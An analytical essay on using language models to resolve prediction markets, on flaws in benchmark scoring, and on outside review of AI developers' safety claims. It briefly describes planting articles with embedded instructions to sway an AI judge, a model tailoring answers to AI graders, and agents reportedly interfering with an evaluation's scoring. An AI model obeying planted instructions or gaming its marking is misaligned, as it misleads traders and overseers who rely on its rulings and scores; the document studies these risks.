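In his essay for a16z crypto, Andrew Hall proposes choosing the model before trading begins. Suppose traders are betting on whether a company will release a certain AI system by 30 June. The market's creator writes the criteria and names the exact version of a language model, its prompt and the sources it may consult. A blockchain stores these choices so that nobody can quietly change them, and traders who dislike them can stay away. After the deadline, the model gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and returns an answer with reasons, which determines who gets paid.

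Hall argues that such a judge can't take a bribe or hold tokens, and that nobody can change the rules halfway through. A manipulator would have to corrupt the model's sources or training data, which he considers harder than bribing a voter or editing a map. He accepts that models make mistakes, but thinks traders can allow for them if they know which model will be used. The firm that published the essay invests in this industry, and Hall advises technology companies and blockchain protocols, so neither is disinterested.

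Traders may be able to allow for the model's mistakes, but the price will then be a worse guide to the event's probability, as it would be with any unreliable judge. Committing to a model also wouldn't have settled the Venezuelan question unless the prompt said which kind of source to follow. But traders could have tested the model on similar cases first, which they can't do with a committee.

Naming the model that will judge a question also doesn't guarantee that its answer can be reproduced. Bankless, a crypto news site, explains that different chips can produce different results from the same model and code, so anyone repeating a ruling needs identical chips and software that does the calculations in a strict order. Many questions about AI also stay open for years, and the developer may retire the model in that time. A platform can keep its own copy of an open-weight model (one whose developer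 has published the trained parameters), but that copy may be far behind the newest models when the question comes due.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Chainlink and UMA, two companies that run oracles, have tested automated resolvers. Chainlink reported its tests in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, and UMA (2025) reported its own in a June post about its Optimistic Truth Bot. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) used only markets that someone had challenged in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*. Tarun Kota of Yale used Kalshi questions in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch tested their own system on questions it had generated.

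| Test | Questions | Best result | "Correct" means matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainlink | 1,660 outcomes from large Polymarket markets | 89.3% | Polymarket's recorded outcome |
| UMA | More than 3,000 markets, mainly on Polymarket | 78% | The outcome of UMA's human process |
| Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | 89.6% | UMA's final ruling |
| Kota | 1,189 Kalshi questions | 83.4% | Kalshi's ruling |
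| Bosse and colleagues | 100 of 1,499 generated questions | About 95% | An expert's own check of the facts |

Only Bosse and colleagues measured whether the answers were true. In the other tests, a model that correctly ruled No on the Ukraine minerals deal would have been scored as wrong. UMA claims in its post that its voters "always converge on the truth", which would mean the bot is wrong whenever it disagrees with them.

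A model's rate of agreement with a platform can differ substantially from its true accuracy. Suppose a model agrees with a platform on 89.6% of Yes/No questions, and the platform is wrong on 5%. The model's true accuracy would be 94.6% if it got all of those 5% right, and 84.6% if it repeated all the platform's mistakes. Nobody knows the platform's error rate on disputed markets, where it is probably highest.

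The figures for UMA also depend on which markets count. Kota gives the bot's accuracy as about 90% in one place and 78% in another, citing a July post by UMA (2025) that contains no accuracy figures. Both numbers come from the June post, where UMA advertises "upwards of 90%" but reports 78% across all markets. The bot reached 95% on markets that ended in a plain Yes or No, and 99.3% on sports and asset prices, where it can write a short program to fetch the answer. Its accuracy was 72% on markets about how often someone would say a word. UMA attributes much of the gap between 78% and 95% to caution, because the bot answers "too early" when the evidence is thin. Wrongly answering "too early" delays a payout, which is usually less harmful than paying the wrong people.

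Chainlink's resolver, built on GPT-4o, did just as well on sports (99.7%) but reached only 84.3% on politics. It had trouble with dates and with counting events over time, such as whether Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. These results may overstate its accuracy because, as Kota points out, Chainlink chose heavily traded markets, which get plenty of press coverage, and didn't exclude events that GPT-4o might have learned about in training.

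Wen and colleagues told their models to search only for information from before UMA's decision but did not enforce this, so a model could have read the ruling it was meant to reproduce. Many of the 259 markets may also have been easy to judge by the time they closed, since most challenges concern answers that someone proposed too soon. The researchers ran each model three times and took the majority answer, treating agreement among the runs as a sign of reliability. But GPT-4o's search version matched UMA less often than ordinary GPT-4o did (71% of the time versus 78%), even though its answers were more consistent.

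The 95% from Bosse and colleagues is the most informative figure, but it applies to questions selected for automated resolution. Their system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, all of which another AI agent had rated "very certainly" resolvable by an automated system. With only 100 rulings checked, the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. The system also tended not to annul questions. It used three copies of Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 ruling when they disagreed. The Gemini copies alone wouldn't have annulled any questions, while the expert would have annulled three of the 100.

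Questions about AI may be harder than average. In Kota's test, accuracy fell to 58% on 50 questions about companies and 60% on ten about science and technology. All these models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at finding evidence and handling dates. UMA's previous attempt, about a year before the Optimistic Truth Bot, reached only 60%. But better models won't remove the disagreements that come from vague criteria.

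### Voting and passing cases to people

Kota gave three models from different developers the same ten or so sources for each question. The best single model matched Kalshi 82.4% of the time. A vote among all three, weighted by confidence, raised this to 83.4%, or 12 more questions out of 1,189. Three judges with independent errors would be expected to reach about 91%, but these models were often wrong on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

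On one question, the three models had to judge whether the S&P 500 had risen above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the end of the year. It had, but the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models answered No. They treated a lack of reports as evidence that nothing had happened. Bosse and colleagues saw the same problem when they asked their Gemini agents whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The agents got it wrong because the answer was in a database and they found no news story about it. Models could easily make the same mistake when judging whether an AI company filed a safety report.

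Kota also had the models debate by reading one another's reasoning and revising their answers, and accuracy was only 76%, seven points below the independent vote. He attributes the drop to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. But the models changed only 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, and a net loss of two answers can't explain a seven-point drop. Most of the gap must have existed before the debate, in a first round that should have been identical to the independent vote. The result is therefore weak evidence against debate.

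Disagreement was more useful as a warning, since the majority was right only 58% of the time when the vote split two to one. When all three models agreed and their average confidence was above 0.91, they were right 97.9% of the time, on 563 questions. A platform could let the models settle those and send the other 626 to people. At the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues' expert needed, this would cut the human work from about 258 hours to 136. Around 12 wrong rulings would still go unchecked, and probably more on new questions, because Kota tested the cutoff on the same questions he used to set it.

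A model should also be able to answer that it doesn't have enough evidence, which Kota's rules didn't allow. UMA's bot waits five minutes after a "too early" answer and tries again. In 2025 the bot still only posted recommendations, and UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) describes a permanent arrangement in which AI proposes answers and humans decide. But users of Metaculus (2023) have given a 70% chance that AI will be resolving the site's Yes/No questions by 2030.

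### Finding bad criteria before trading

Models could prevent some disputes by flagging vague criteria before a market opens. But when Wen and colleagues asked four models to pick out the disputed markets from an even mix of disputed and undisputed ones, the best was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* describes a more successful attempt using 10,000 contracts from Kalshi and Polymarket. A language model graded each contract's rules for ten kinds of flaw, and a separate statistical model learned which grades tended to precede disputes. When given a disputed and an undisputed contract, the statistical model picked the disputed one about three times in four. The warning signs were a vaguely defined question, uncertainty about which person or thing counted, and the lack of a named source.

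The two studies' results probably differ partly because Free Systems left out challenges to premature answers, which have little to do with wording. Its model also learned from thousands of examples, while Wen and colleagues gave theirs twelve. But the language model may have memorized famous disputes such as the one over Zelensky's suit, so Free Systems plans to repeat the test on contracts that haven't resolved yet.

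### Planted evidence

Hall concedes that someone could plant false stories in the sources a model reads, though he expects this to be expensive with major outlets. Publicly committing to a model, prompt and sources lets a manipulator test a false article on the same model in private and rewrite it until the answer changes, which nobody can do with a human judge. The article could also include an instruction to the model, such as to answer Yes, which a badly designed system might follow.

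Using several models gives little protection against planted sources if they all read the same pages. Kota's models did, and he lists planted sources as a danger that his experiment didn't test. An article that fooled two of the three models would split the vote and bring in a person, but one that fooled all three would produce a unanimous wrong answer with no human review. A manipulator would have to corrupt more sources if each model searched separately and every answer required two independent sources.

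UMA says its bot has a different defense, which is to reject an answer if the market price implies at least an 85% chance of the opposite. This could catch a false article or a faulty data feed, because traders who know better won't have moved the price. But if the bot settled real money, a trader could block a correct answer by moving the price, which is the same weakness Kalshi's Super Bowl payout had.

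A successful trick would be worth more if many markets used the same judge. Hall wants platforms to converge on a few well-tested models and prompts, because traders can't easily compare contracts that have different judges. But an article format that fools the standard judge once may fool it in every similar market, and an accidental error would spread just as widely. Running extra copies of the same model catches few of these errors. In the test by Bosse and colleagues, two copies of Gemini 3 Pro with the same prompt disagreed on 70 of 1,499 questions. If each had independently been wrong on 5% of the questions, they would have disagreed on about 142.

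### Models with different leanings

Two models can agree on the facts of a case and still rule differently. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment by members of Kleros, which uses crowdsourced jurors to resolve disputes. They gave language models 99 customer complaints against Lemon, a Latin American crypto exchange, with the same instructions human jurors had received. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' results.

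The next version, Opus 4.8, changed 11 of Opus 4.7's rulings, 10 of them in the company's favor. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant for years, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorized it. Opus 4.7 treated this as probable fraud. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defense was weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim. The experiment doesn't show which version was right, but a company that knew these results would have good reason to name Opus 4.8 in its terms of service.

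Committing to one version of a model prevents a later update from changing the outcome, but it also locks in that version's leanings. The Kleros team recommends large panels of different models, an approach that resembles its own product. A panel would even out differences between models but wouldn't remove a leaning they share. Question writers can address the burden of proof more directly by stating it in the criteria. For example, the criteria should specify whether a company's statement that it gave customers a new AI system before the deadline is enough without other evidence.

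### Questions about the model's own maker

If OpenAI's model has to rule on whether OpenAI met a deadline, traders will reasonably ask whether it favors its maker. Researchers have mostly studied whether models favor their own work, which matters most when they grade test answers. The newest study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight favored their own answers, and showing them the names reduced the effect only slightly.

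Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored one another's choices. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good choices from bad. When choices were labeled, judges gave an average of about 4.9 out of 7 to those labeled as their own and 4.5 to those labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them.

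The two results are compatible if models mainly favor a familiar style of writing, but Chae and colleagues also cite research that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing quality. The label effect doesn't always appear either. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found no average change in scores when ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok judged cybersecurity plans relabeled with their own names. Where a bias does exist, switching to a related model may not help. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text and found that those based on Qwen favored one another in nine of 12 pairings.

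None of these studies tested how a model rules on questions about its own developer. A preference for familiar writing shouldn't matter much when the question is whether a product came out on time, but a reaction to names could, because the question will name the company. Researchers could test this by giving models the same disputes twice and changing only the developer's name.

Until someone does, platforms should exclude models made by any company with an interest in the ruling. This is easy for a market on a product launch, but for a market on which company has the best AI, it would exclude most of the capable judges, so a person should decide the outcome. The exclusion is worthwhile even if the models are unbiased, because a developer that runs the judge on its own servers could change the model without changing its name.

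## Benchmark scores: who holds the answers and who runs the test

Most claims about what a model can do rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Arena's rankings depend on visitors' votes, but a typical benchmark comes with answers written in advance. Each score still depends on who wrote the answers, who can see them, who runs the model and with what set-up, and who marks the results, although it looks like a fact that a resolver can copy. Different organizations can make these decisions. For its olympiad result, OpenAI ran its own model and chose the markers, but it didn't write the problems.

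### When the recorded answer is wrong

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 very hard questions collected from specialists in many fields. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organized the work. Later that year FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29% of them, give or take about four points, had answers that conflicted with published research.

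Scale AI then ran its own check on a similar set of questions and put the error rate at 18%. The rate rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert could make an answer count as wrong. Much of the disagreement between the two audits may therefore come from the voting rule. A question writer who cites a test's error rate is relying on the judgment of another panel.

The organizers' method of choosing questions probably added to the errors. They wanted questions that were too hard for the best models of the time, so they kept the ones that models got wrong. But a model is also marked wrong when its answer is correct and the recorded answer is mistaken. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with mistaken answers, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps the 190 that the models missed and nearly all of the 50 with mistaken answers. About 21% of the finished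 test would have mistaken answers, compared with 5% of the submissions.

Careful review could have removed many of these errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. If a forecasting question names only "Humanity's Last Exam", the resolver now has to choose between the original and a corrected version.

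Even a modest error rate in the answer key limits what a high score can show. Suppose five of a test's 100 recorded answers are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95. A model that scores 93 may have answered 98 questions correctly and lost five points to the errors, or it may have answered only 88 correctly and gained five points by making the same mistakes as the key's writers. So a model that scores 95 could be better or worse than one that scores 93.

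To score 98 on this test, a model would have to match at least three of the five wrong answers in the answer key. It might have seen them during training or picked up the same misconception from the same textbooks. A question on whether any AI will reach 97% could therefore resolve No for a flawless model and Yes for one that had memorized the answers.

Checking a benchmark after a strong model has taken it can reveal some of these errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems. The experts rechecked their solutions, found subtle errors, and agreed that the model had been right each time. Its final score was 49 out of 50, or 98%. If there were four such problems, the first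 marking would have given it 90%.

The one remaining failure was a problem that no agent solved. Its solution depends on what Chandra and colleagues call "some play on the terms in the prompt". They chose to keep problems that agents could solve, so their collection avoids the filter that concentrated errors in *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Rechecking only the answers that a model appears to have got wrong can raise its score but never lower it. If the model and the expert made the same mistake, the recheck would miss it. A shared mistake is unlikely to happen by chance here, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, but it is still possible because some of the experts used AI to help solve their problems. A fairer check would also include a random sample of the answers marked correct, and would hide from the experts which model gave each answer.

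### Who could see FrontierMath's answers

Even a benchmark with correct answers is a poor measure of a model that has already seen them. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, was meant to avoid this by using only new, unpublished problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2.0% by any model. The public learned the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

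Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI had kept quiet because OpenAI had apparently told it to say nothing until o3's unveiling, and that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems. According to a post cited by The Decoder, they didn't know about OpenAI's role even after the announcement, and most had expected only Epoch AI to use their work. Their confidentiality agreements barred them from sharing the problems but didn't specify who else would get a copy.

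Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was holding back for its own checks. That set wasn't finished when OpenAI announced o3's score, so nobody had tested the model on it. OpenAI had also agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and one of its researchers said the company hadn't used them to guide o3's development.

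The crudest way for a developer to benefit from having the answers is to train on them. It can also mark many attempts privately and report only the best, one of the advantages Tao listed for the olympiad. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either, but outsiders had to take its word for that.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the publicly released version of OpenAI's o3, which scored about 10%. A bet that o3 would reach 20% would have won by OpenAI's figure and lost by Epoch AI's. The gap had several innocent explanations. OpenAI had given the model a lot of computing time in December and may have used better supporting software. The problem set had changed, from 180 problems to 290. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had previewed. With so many differences, the gap is weak evidence of cheating, but it does show that customers didn't get the model behind the headline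 score.

Running the December model on the held-back problems would have been a much better test, but 50 problems can reveal only a large leak. A model that solves 25% of such problems on average would usually solve between 7 and 18 of the 50, so a score of 5 would be suspicious, but 9 could easily be bad luck.

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. These disclosures, along with the held-back solutions, let forecasters decide beforehand how much to trust a sponsor's score, but they don't change who owns the problems OpenAI paid for.

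Since the argument over o3, FrontierMath has gained a harder level, Tier 4, now in its second version, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on it. According to the same announcement, the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Nobody can leak the answer to an unsolved problem, so those results are better evidence of ability than another point on FrontierMath would be.

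### One model, two set-ups

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the goal and rules by trying things, and the score depends partly on how many actions this takes compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, though it scored 70.3% on the foundation's standard set-up.

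The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. Under the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. With what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and software condenses the record when it gets long. Three models have results under both:

| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
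| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI had pushed for this change. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly because the official software made the model forget. The Decoder gives the model's official score as 7.8% and reports ARC Prize's reply that it leaves out each company's special settings to keep the comparison fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of score, clearly labeled.

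OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9% score, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the benchmark's own software gave 62.7%. The objection to the publicity is fair, but the headline goes too far. Similar settings had only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, so most of the 99.9% can't have come from the adapter alone. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% suggests a gain of 92 percentage points, but the gain on the standard set-up was 55.

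An adapter that preserves memory also differs from software built to beat particular games. The Decoder describes a test in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using hand-built software, scored 97.1% in a game the software's programmers knew and 0% in one they didn't. ARC Prize's runs with the adapter used hidden games, and the adapter doesn't contain a strategy for any of them.

### What ARC Prize verifies

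ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from hidden tasks and the foundation's official process. ARC Prize's testing policy calls these tasks "semi-private" because running a commercial model means sending them to the developer's servers. Developers must agree not to keep the data. The foundation admits that some tasks may leak anyway, so it watches for suspicious changes in the gap between scores on public and hidden tasks, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

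AI laboratories are among the ARC Prize Foundation's donors. Its policy lists the donors, gives them no special access to hidden tasks and doesn't let them delay a result. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a laboratory must stay out of decisions about testing or publishing its results. Three outside academics review the policy but not each score. The foundation still needs donations, but outsiders can watch recordings of each ARC-AGI-3 run it publishes to see what the model did.

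The cost limit could still decide a bet. The policy caps the cost of a test at $10,000, and a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also mentions this limit. Yet ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists 12 runs that each cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. If a question named "the verified leaderboard" as its source, a losing trader could argue that the foundation's rules excluded the winning run.

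ARC Prize also uses a single run rather than an average. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the standard set-up ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it did, and it did better with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than on the lowest reasoning setting. Anyone writing criteria should therefore state whether the best result at any setting counts. With the adapter, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on all six settings, so the choice of setting hardly matters.

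The set-up can change which company wins. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard set-up with 81.2%. A market on who has the best ARC-AGI-3 score would pay Anthropic's backers if the standard set-up counts and OpenAI's if the other does. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's separate competition for open-source systems with 72.56%.

The standard score is better for a question that compares companies, because every model gets the same software. If the question is whether AI can do the task at all, the adapter score makes more sense, because a model that succeeds with its ordinary memory features has still done the task. If a question opened before September 2026 and refers only to a "verified score", the resolver should use the standard score, because the foundation's official scores came from that set-up when forecasters made their predictions.

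### Marking the answers

Marking, which looks like the easiest of the four jobs, can be difficult because physicists can write the same formula in many ways, and a program may not recognize that two versions are equal. Chandra and colleagues rewrote their questions to ask for numbers, because a language model comparing the formulas would have added its own mistakes. For example, they added a list of values to plug in to a question about how often hypothetical particles called axions turn into light, and the agents had to return two numerical rates.

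After the final runs, the team noticed that two prompts hadn't fully specified which conventions to use, so it changed the marking to accept the different choices the agents made. This is reasonable, but the team made the change after seeing the answers, and a resolver would need to know whether to use the score from before or after it.

One early mistake can also lose an agent several marks. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it, largely because it got a sign wrong near the start of a set of linked problems. Each agent attempted the full test only once under each condition, so a second run could have changed the order of agents with similar scores.

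Automatic marking can make scores too high or too low. KernelBench, which tests how well models write code for graphics chips, overstated how often the code was correct by about 31% because its checks missed unusual inputs. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, websites changed after the designers had written the marking program. The program then failed to count some successes, and scores on the browser tasks came out about 28% too low. An error like this could lower a model's score even though the model had not changed, and someone who had bet on steady progress could lose the bet as a result.

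If a language model does the marking, the model under test can learn to tailor its answers to the marker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at working out what an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user wanted. That is one writer's impression, but it suggests how a score could rise without the work improving. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that AI agents had interfered with the scoring of a July evaluation. The marking program and its answers therefore need to be kept where the model can't reach them.

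### Writing a question that a score can settle

Suppose someone wants to forecast whether AI will master ARC-AGI-3 without special software by the middle of 2027. The criteria could read as follows:

*Resolves Yes if ARC Prize publishes, by 31 August 2027, a score of at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private tasks with the Standard harness, for any model that its developer released to the public by 30 June 2027. The best result at any reasoning setting counts, whatever the run cost.*

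The separate publication deadline avoids the timing problem that arose with Strategy's bitcoin sale, because ARC Prize allows itself up to 30 days to publish and may not start testing a model until after the release. The words "whatever the run cost" prevent an argument over the $10,000 cap. The question still doesn't cover every AI system. ARC Prize chooses what to test and normally requires commercial models to come from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, so a strong model from a small laboratory might never get a verified score.

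The threshold should leave room for mistakes in the test. For ARC-AGI-3, 90% is reasonable, because people have solved all the games and other models have scored close to 100% with the adapter. If 5% of a test's answers may be wrong, whether a model reaches 97% would depend partly on those errors, so a threshold of 85% would be safer. A question that depends on a difference of one or two points should use the average of several runs.

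As with a leaderboard, the criteria should count any correction the benchmark's owner makes before the publication deadline, if the owner applies it to every model. If the owner withdraws the score and doesn't replace it in time, annulling the question is fairer than ruling No.

A developer's own score can settle a question about what the developer will announce, but a question about what its model can do should be settled by a test that someone else runs and marks, using tasks whose answers the developer has never had. If only the developer has run the test, the question's criteria can allow a few months for an outside result and provide for annulment if none appears. That would have been long enough for a bet on o3, since Epoch AI's measurement came about four months after OpenAI's.

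## Safety claims: who can overrule a developer

A developer's claim that its model poses a low risk has no answer key, whereas a benchmark has one, even if some of its answers are wrong. The clearest proof that the claim was wrong would be a catastrophe. The developer decides what counts as low risk, runs most of the tests, writes the report and announces the conclusion. Outsiders can review that work, but mostly on terms the developer sets.

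### How Anthropic reached "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers the risks from the models the company had as of 15 July. Its case on misalignment, which means that a model acts on goals its developer didn't intend, rests on eight linked claims. Several describe the models, which Anthropic considers unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Other claims describe the safeguards, such as monitoring, that would limit the harm if a model misbehaved. Anthropic calls its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed, pervasive misalignment, so its case depends heavily on the models not having it.

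A simplified formula shows how the pieces fit together. Let c be the chance that a model could cause a catastrophe if it tried and nothing stopped it, m the chance that it would try, and s the chance that safeguards would stop it:

risk = c × m × (1 − s)

If c is 2%, m is 10% and s is 50%, the risk is 0.1%. A developer can reach a low figure with a weak model, a well-behaved model or strong safeguards, and a reader needs to know which of these the result depends on.

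The developer also sets the thresholds. Anthropic reports changing two of them since its previous risk report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for chemical and biological weapons. Revising thresholds may be sensible, because they can become outdated, as the criteria for "weakly general" AI did. But forecasters would object if a platform rewrote a question's criteria shortly before ruling on it.

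Developers sometimes rule against themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that bioweapon filters had been missing from the contractor chats for eleven months. These disclosures are evidence of candor, but they also show how much outsiders depend on the company to tell them what went wrong.

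### Who decides inside the company

The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 gave final authority over these decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors. Employees could report suspected violations anonymously.

Anthropic replaced those versions in 2026. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objects that the new policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. He also says that a second document, the "frontier compliance framework", places no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists these complaints alongside the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defends both changes as necessary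 for flexibility. That flexibility means a reviewer who finds the safety case inadequate can no longer point to a promise to stop.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a stronger role for the committee, which can overrule the executives and halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it. But the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring and so gains when the company does well.

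Neither company's framework gives an outside reviewer a veto. Both companies publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards, with major releases. Anthropic also publishes its periodic risk reports, with some passages removed. The August report includes a review, written by Anthropic's own model Claude, of the misalignment assessment.

### METR's October review

On 20 October, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could check whether Anthropic's reasoning followed from its evidence, but they largely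 had to trust the company's account of that evidence.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or on training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

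In the formula, METR was relying on a small c, and that kind of reassurance stops holding as models improve. If c rises from 2% to 50% while m and s stay the same, the risk rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. A reader who remembers only that METR agreed with Anthropic in October could easily apply that verdict to a later model it doesn't fit.

The doubt about detection also limits how much a reviewer's agreement should reassure a reader. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the reviewer then reports that it is low. If the reviewer would report low risk in 95% of low-risk cases but also in 60% of high-risk ones, the reader's estimate should fall only to about 6.6%. If the reviewer would make that mistake in just 10% of high-risk cases, it should fall to about 1.2%. Nobody knows the real error rates.

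METR also saw examples in the internal version of the report that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. Its feedback led METR to make minor changes to the wording and method, but not to any conclusion. Anthropic had already conceded some of the same points in its own list of limitations, which says that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. After METR's first review, in 2025, Anthropic also largely agreed with the reviewers, without endorsing every concern, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

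### Accepting the answer but not the argument

An earlier METR review shows more clearly how a reviewer can accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people at the company used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a No.

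Small surveys are weak evidence even when everyone agrees. If 14% of a large staff would answer Yes, a random sample of 20 would contain no Yes answers about one time in twenty. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, when a model could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before it could do all of it.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields by itself, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. Anthropic then revised the report, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the new version still didn't adequately support the conclusion.

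An olympiad coordinator would give few marks for a correct answer with a broken proof. A safety reviewer has a further reason to be strict, because the developer will probably use the same kind of argument for its next model, when the kind of later evidence that supported this conclusion won't exist yet. Forecasting questions should also separate whether the conclusion is right from whether the argument supports it. On this review, "Will METR agree that the risk is low?" would have resolved Yes, and "Will METR find that the report supports its conclusion?" would have resolved No.

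### What the public version left out

In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR had much more access to internal data this time. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

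Anthropic's public and internal reports gave different impressions of how close its models were to doubling the speed of its research. The public report described the speedup as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the internal estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

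Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But a company's choice between "not yet two" and "about two" can determine whether readers think it has passed a threshold, and only someone with the internal report could see how narrow the margin was.

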